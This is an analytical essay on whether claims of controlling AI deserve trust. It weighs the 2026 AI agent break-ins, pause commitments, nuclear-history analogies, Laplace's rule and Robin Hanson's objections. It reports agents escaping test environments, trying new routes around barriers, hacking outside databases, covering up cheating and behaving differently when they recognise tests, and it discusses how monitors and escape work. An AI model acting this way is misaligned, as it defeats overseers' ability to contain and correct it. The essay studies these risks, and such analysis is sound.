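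Amodei still wrote that month that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders have little way of checking that promise, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. The earlier commitment tied a pause to measurable abilities, so outsiders had a better chance of noticing a breach. However, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and has hired METR to investigate its break-ins for an initial eight weeks.

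David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questioned whether companies needed an agreement. WYSO quotes him telling Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "go ahead" and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that slowing down was in their own interest because they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He is partly right, since OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack without waiting for its rivals, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. But a pause after a scandal is easier to sustain than one that lasts until a safety problem is solved. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and Anthropic's decision in February is an example.

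Fifteen days after Trump's post about guardrails, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start inspecting companies before those standards exist. The first deadline has not passed, so it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their commitments. It will be easy to check whether they have hired auditors, but much harder to tell whether the auditors can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to report.

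Amodei wants Congress to go further. In his second essay he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and limit how quickly companies could use AI to build stronger AI. He also supports seeking an agreement with China, and welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents. An international agreement would face the verification problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, and neither the hotline nor the accord is meant to solve it.

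### Whether small failures improve control

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". The companies argue, roughly, that a small failure lets them find and correct a weakness before models become more dangerous. Some later events support this argument. Anthropic discovered its own break-ins because OpenAI had published its failure, and Meta disclosed its case within two weeks of Anthropic's review. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models in all training and tests that involve tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. After the attack, Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to slow development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

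But OpenAI's timeline shows that people may learn nothing from an early failure. Staff had seen signs of trouble in May and dealt with an outage in July, yet the agents got out again as soon as the tests resumed. A warning helps only if the people who see it understand it and tell someone with the authority to stop the work. Aviation built this into its reporting system, but OpenAI did not write clearer rules on who can halt a run until after the attack.

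The lessons may also go out of date quickly. Developers replace their models within months, whereas an airline can fix a fault and fly the same type of aircraft for decades. Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps and says that models become harder to monitor as they advance. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Some people who run them will not have monitors or auditors, and a few will want the models to attack.

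## How far the historical record applies to AI

The break-ins of 2026 are the most direct evidence about controlling AI, but they come from a few companies over a few months. People who want a longer record look to nuclear weapons, the space shuttle and the smallpox laboratory. They usually argue that people who were sure they could control a powerful technology were often wrong, that confidence about controlling AI is the same kind of confidence, and that listeners should therefore treat a claim of control as less likely to be true than the speaker says.

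The conclusion follows if both premises hold. But "often" and "the same kind" are vague, and the size of the discount depends on what they mean.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple rule in the eighteenth century for estimating a rate from a short record. Applied to claims of control, it gives the chance that the next claim will fail as

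(failures + 1) / (cases + 2).

The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. With no cases, it gives a 50% chance of failure, and with thousands, it gives almost exactly the observed rate.

Suppose a historian picks eight past claims about controlling powerful technologies. Five failed: that the American atomic monopoly would last for decades, that the odds of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100,000, that the Birmingham laboratory was fit to hold smallpox, that fences and the sea would keep a rabbit virus on Wardang Island, and that nobody else would get hold of an NSA hacking tool. Three held: that countries would phase out CFCs, that most gene splicing was safe with ordinary precautions, and that the first atomic bomb would not set fire to the air. Laplace's rule then gives a 6/10, or 60%, chance that the next such claim will fail.

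The historian then adds twelve little-known successes, such as vaccine factories that never leaked. With the same five failures, the estimated failure rate is now 6/22, or 27%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has compiled such a list using a rule that ignores how the claims turned out. With 995 uneventful successes instead of 15, the estimate would be 0.6%, and 99% confidence would have been too low.

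Claims from a single field can prove right or wrong, so a historian who cites only one case is choosing the result. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that scientists on the atomic bomb project asked in 1942 whether an explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, and they were right. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release energy equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react.

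Even a fair sample of eight would leave a lot of uncertainty. On Laplace's starting assumption, there is a 90% chance that the true failure rate is between about 35% and 83%. For the list of twenty, the range is about 13% to 44%. The starting assumption also affects the estimate. Someone who initially expected one claim in ten to fail, and held that view as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases, would estimate a failure rate of 33% from the list of eight and 20% from the list of twenty.

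### Successes that owed something to luck

The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. Adding the Biological Weapons Convention to the list of eight as a failure, because the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale, gives a 64% chance of failure under Laplace's rule. Adding it as a success, because the treaty reduced the danger anyway, as Trager argues, gives 55%.

Control of nuclear weapons is the hardest case to judge. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and only nine countries have them. But in September 2026 two experts argued in the journal Foreign Affairs that people who cite this record as a model for AI overstate its success. According to a Russian version of their essay on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, pressure from the superpowers often did more than international institutions to stop the bomb spreading. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes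 after the United States offered them protection and access to its markets and threatened to end military support. Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. Governments determined enough to resist the pressure still built the bomb.

The experts also think luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably achieving a goal. By that definition, 81 years without nuclear war may be a good result that nobody fully controlled.

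Some of the restraint may also be temporary. Robichaud says in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a nuclear bomb as a hedge. If several of them built one in the 2030s, historians would probably judge the preceding decades differently.

Another weakness of Laplace's rule here is that it treats all the cases as equally likely to fail, although different kinds of control fail for different reasons. For a promise to keep an AI model's weights from thieves, the relevant record is that of keeping other secrets, which is poor. For a promise that a well-tested filter will block a known kind of attack, the more relevant record is that of engineering with frequent feedback, which is much better.

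History alone therefore cannot show how often confidence in control has been misplaced. The laboratory experiments are better evidence for the premise, because most psychologists chose their questions before they knew how people would answer. They show a general tendency to be overconfident, and the historical cases show that governments and expert organisations can be overconfident too.

### Whether the bomb is a fair comparison

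Much of the debate about whether AI resembles earlier technologies concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of the bomb, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. They repeatedly note the same differences: AI is software, it is advancing faster, private companies lead its development, inspectors would find it harder to check, and people disagree about the danger.

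Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful in three ways even if the technologies are not much alike. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It can show what is unlikely to work, as when researchers study International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections and conclude that they would not work for software. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments seriously considered international ownership of uranium in 1946.

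None of these uses produces a probability. A researcher can learn from the Baruch Plan that rivals reject a deal that would lock in one country's lead, but not how likely a deal on AI is. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is a single case, and Ord warns that we cannot see from history what would have happened otherwise. Hatz also left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI. A sceptic who thought there was nothing to learn from nuclear history probably wouldn't have written a paper that qualified, so we cannot tell from the 43 works how many experts find the comparison useful.

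A difference between AI and the bomb matters here only if it affects why control succeeded or failed. By that test, the most important difference is that AI models are easier to copy. Inspectors can look for the uranium that a bomb needs. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the Foreign Affairs essay, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think hardly anyone could stop an openly released model from spreading, and put more hope in norms about how people use AI. The NSA's leaked hacking tool is a closer precedent than uranium, and a less encouraging one for people who expect to keep a model secret.

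Private ownership makes AI less different from earlier technologies than it may seem. Daalder objects in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments forbid private companies to own nuclear weapons but let them build a technology that one of their own chief executives compares to weaponisable nuclear material. Who makes the decisions does differ, but DuPont built the American plutonium plant under a government contract, and private utilities own many of the world's reactors and still answer to regulators. Governments have controlled private firms in dangerous industries before, though they usually started before the firms were as rich as today's AI companies.

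State ownership did not guarantee safety either. Two physicists at Los Alamos died after accidents in 1945 and 1946 with the same plutonium core. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that such accidents suggest neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety. This does not follow, since regulated airlines have also had crashes, yet flying has become far safer.

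Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds one useful parallel between nuclear weapons and AI in how few people make the decisions. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can release a model that others might use to harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to launch first, and some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. When one person decides, overconfidence matters a great deal because nobody else's judgment can offset it.

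A ban on AI is harder to sustain because AI has so many uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats this range of uses as a fundamental difference from nuclear technology. Sweden could give up the bomb without affecting its factories or hospitals, but a country that gave up advanced AI would lose benefits across most of its economy. American controls on encryption failed partly for a similar reason.

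The two Foreign Affairs experts add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, a single event that turns an abstract fear into political action. They think the 2026 break-ins cannot have that effect because they did no large-scale damage and seem remote to most people. But Hiroshima did not bring nuclear weapons under control by itself. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. A similar shock might persuade governments that AI is dangerous without helping them trust one another.

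### A technology that can work against its limits

An AI agent can study a barrier, find one route closed and try another, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Uranium can't do this, and neither could the rabbit virus that escaped from Wardang Island.

This undermines the usual way of calculating safety, which is to estimate how often parts break by chance. Suppose each way of attacking a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. If accidents test the barrier ten times a year, the chance of a breach that year is about 1%. If agents searching for a weak point make 3,000 different attempts in a night, the chance of a breach that night is about 95%.

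In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm write that they see little evidence of agents acting of their own volition, in the Hugging Face attack or elsewhere. They think new risks usually look a lot like old ones. But they accept that the agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Barriers have to withstand such behaviour whether or not the agents act of their own volition.

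Some barriers failed in the past because someone was trying to get past them. Klaus Fuchs and the CIA programmer who leaked hacking tools were both trusted insiders. Accidents such as leaking pipes are therefore a weaker historical guide to AI agents than cases involving spies, hackers and dishonest employees. But in those cases a person had to carry the secret out, whereas a contained AI system may itself try to escape, and hundreds of copies can work together.

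### What may make AI easier to control

Some differences favour the people trying to control AI. Training a leading model may take 100,000 chips, which at about a kilowatt each draw roughly 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, so a government would struggle to hide such a site from its rivals. Several of the researchers Hatz reviews therefore want governments to control chips as they control uranium. One of them, Mauricio Baker, thinks checks on an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checks on nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on the hardware.

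The comparison between chips and uranium is imperfect, because chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling chips does little once somebody has released a trained model. Control over computing sites is therefore most useful for the largest training runs. Even for those, the protection is temporary, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed.

Developers can also study AI in ways that nobody could study a rival government or a reactor. After its break-ins, for example, Anthropic could rerun the models to see what else they might have done. Historians cannot test whether the Politburo of 1971 would have approved the germ weapons programme under a stricter treaty. A company can test the same model on thousands of versions of a dangerous choice before release, although a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside the test.

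Unlike plutonium, AI models can also be trained to refuse harmful tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that a model's training can itself be a barrier. Hundreds of other agents took part, so that barrier is not yet dependable.

These advantages belong mostly to a few companies and to the governments that can inspect them. They would shrink if many people could train or run equally strong models without monitoring. Confidence that a particular company will control its own model is therefore easier to justify than confidence that everyone will control theirs.

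### Hanson's case against blocking change

The economist Robin Hanson draws the opposite lesson from history. In *This Time Is Always Different*, a 2026 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people have lived through many huge changes in the last few centuries, nearly all of them unprecedented in some respect. People who feared the latest change had usually welcomed some earlier ones, and could explain why this one was different. Regions where they blocked a change, he says, did quite badly on average. He accepts that each change probably risked huge losses, but he would want concrete reasons to expect AI to be worse than the others before resisting it.

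He rejects the claims that AI systems will merge into a single agent, that they are like an alien species and that nobody can forecast their effects. He does not think other differences, such as greater speed or intelligence, set AI apart from the big changes that people have survived and mostly gained from. He would set up insurance against job losses and use legal liability to modestly deter the worst outcomes.

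Hanson also objects specifically to a pause. Past opponents of a technology usually blocked it indefinitely, until outside forces undid the ban, and he knows of no committee that waited until a change seemed safe and then allowed it. He argues that a committee able to enforce a pause everywhere would need frighteningly large powers, and that people would learn little during the pause because they learn about AI mostly by using it.

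His strongest point is that being unprecedented is not reason enough for alarm. But his argument, too, depends on which cases are chosen, and the post doesn't list blocked changes, so readers can't check how they turned out on average. The Ottoman delay in Turkish printing fits his claim, but American regulators' refusal to approve the sedative thalidomide in the early 1960s doesn't, because it spared the country most of the severe birth defects the drug caused in thousands of children elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol doesn't fit either, because it stopped a technology almost everywhere and went well.

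A more basic reply is that regional blocks are weak evidence about harm that is global and irreversible. Blocking a technology goes badly in large part because the region falls behind neighbours who accept it. If everyone waited, nobody would fall behind, though everyone would lose the benefits for a while. A region can also change its mind, as the Ottoman government did, but nobody could reverse a change that killed everyone or permanently ended human control.

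The record of past changes is not very reassuring, even ignoring the selection effect that no surviving history could include a change that ended humanity. If there had been 50 huge changes and none had ended humanity, Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 2% chance of doing so. That figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption, so it shows only that a few dozen good outcomes cannot rule out a rare disaster.

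In partial reply, Hanson argues that a global authority strong enough to stop AI might itself do lasting damage, so the cautious choice may not be reversible either. Choosing between these views requires judging which mistake would be harder to undo, and the history of regional bans has no clear example of either.

He also disagrees with many of his opponents about what would count as a loss. He sees AI systems as humanity's descendants, expects them to disagree with people and win conflicts against them, and thinks people should be as indulgent towards AI as towards their own children. He grants that there is some risk that AI will kill people but does not expect it to. Someone who shares this view would see losing control to AI as closer to an inheritance than a disaster, whatever the historical failure rate.

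### What discounting would mean in practice

Suppose a company says there is a 1% chance that its test environment will fail, and a listener weights that figure and the record of similar claims equally. The combined estimate is about 14% if similar claims failed 27% of the time, and about 30% if they failed 60% of the time. The equal weighting is as arbitrary as the failure rates, and it should change with the evidence. The company's figure deserves more weight if the company has tested the barrier against thousands of determined attacks and published the results. It deserves less if the company is predicting how a much stronger future model will behave, for the same reason that a calculated risk of one in a billion deserves little trust if the argument behind it could be flawed.

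The exact figure often matters less than it seems. Imagine that a second barrier costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if the first one failed. It is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 2%, so estimates of 14% and 30% both justify buying it, while the company's own estimate of 1% does not. A rough discount can therefore be enough to act on, even though nobody can say precisely how large it should be.

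Discounting a forecast means widening its range in both directions. The CIA and Kennedy both misjudged the spread of the bomb by a factor of about four or more, in opposite directions. An official who expects a rival's AI to be 12 months behind could apply a factor of four each way and plan for a gap of three months to four years.

To prepare for a control failing, a company can decide before a dangerous test who has the authority to stop it, set up an alarm that does not depend on the barrier it monitors, and list the outsiders to warn. It can also choose a second barrier with a different design, so that one flaw does not defeat both. Governments can require much of this without waiting for a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider domestic governance the harder and more urgent task for AI, as it was for nuclear weapons.

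Confident predictions of disaster should be treated the same way. Homeland Security News Wire reasonably objects that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that people who warn of catastrophe should show the steps that lead to it. Bethe and his colleagues could answer their question with known physics. Nobody has an equation for what a group of AI agents will do, so confidence that disaster will or won't happen lacks that kind of support.

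Discounting confidence in control does not settle whether companies should build more advanced AI. Someone who accepts the discount could still favour building, because the benefits seem large or because rivals might build something worse, or could favour a pause. But people who propose a pause are also claiming that governments and companies will keep to the agreement and that inspectors will catch the ones that do not, so the same discount applies to them.
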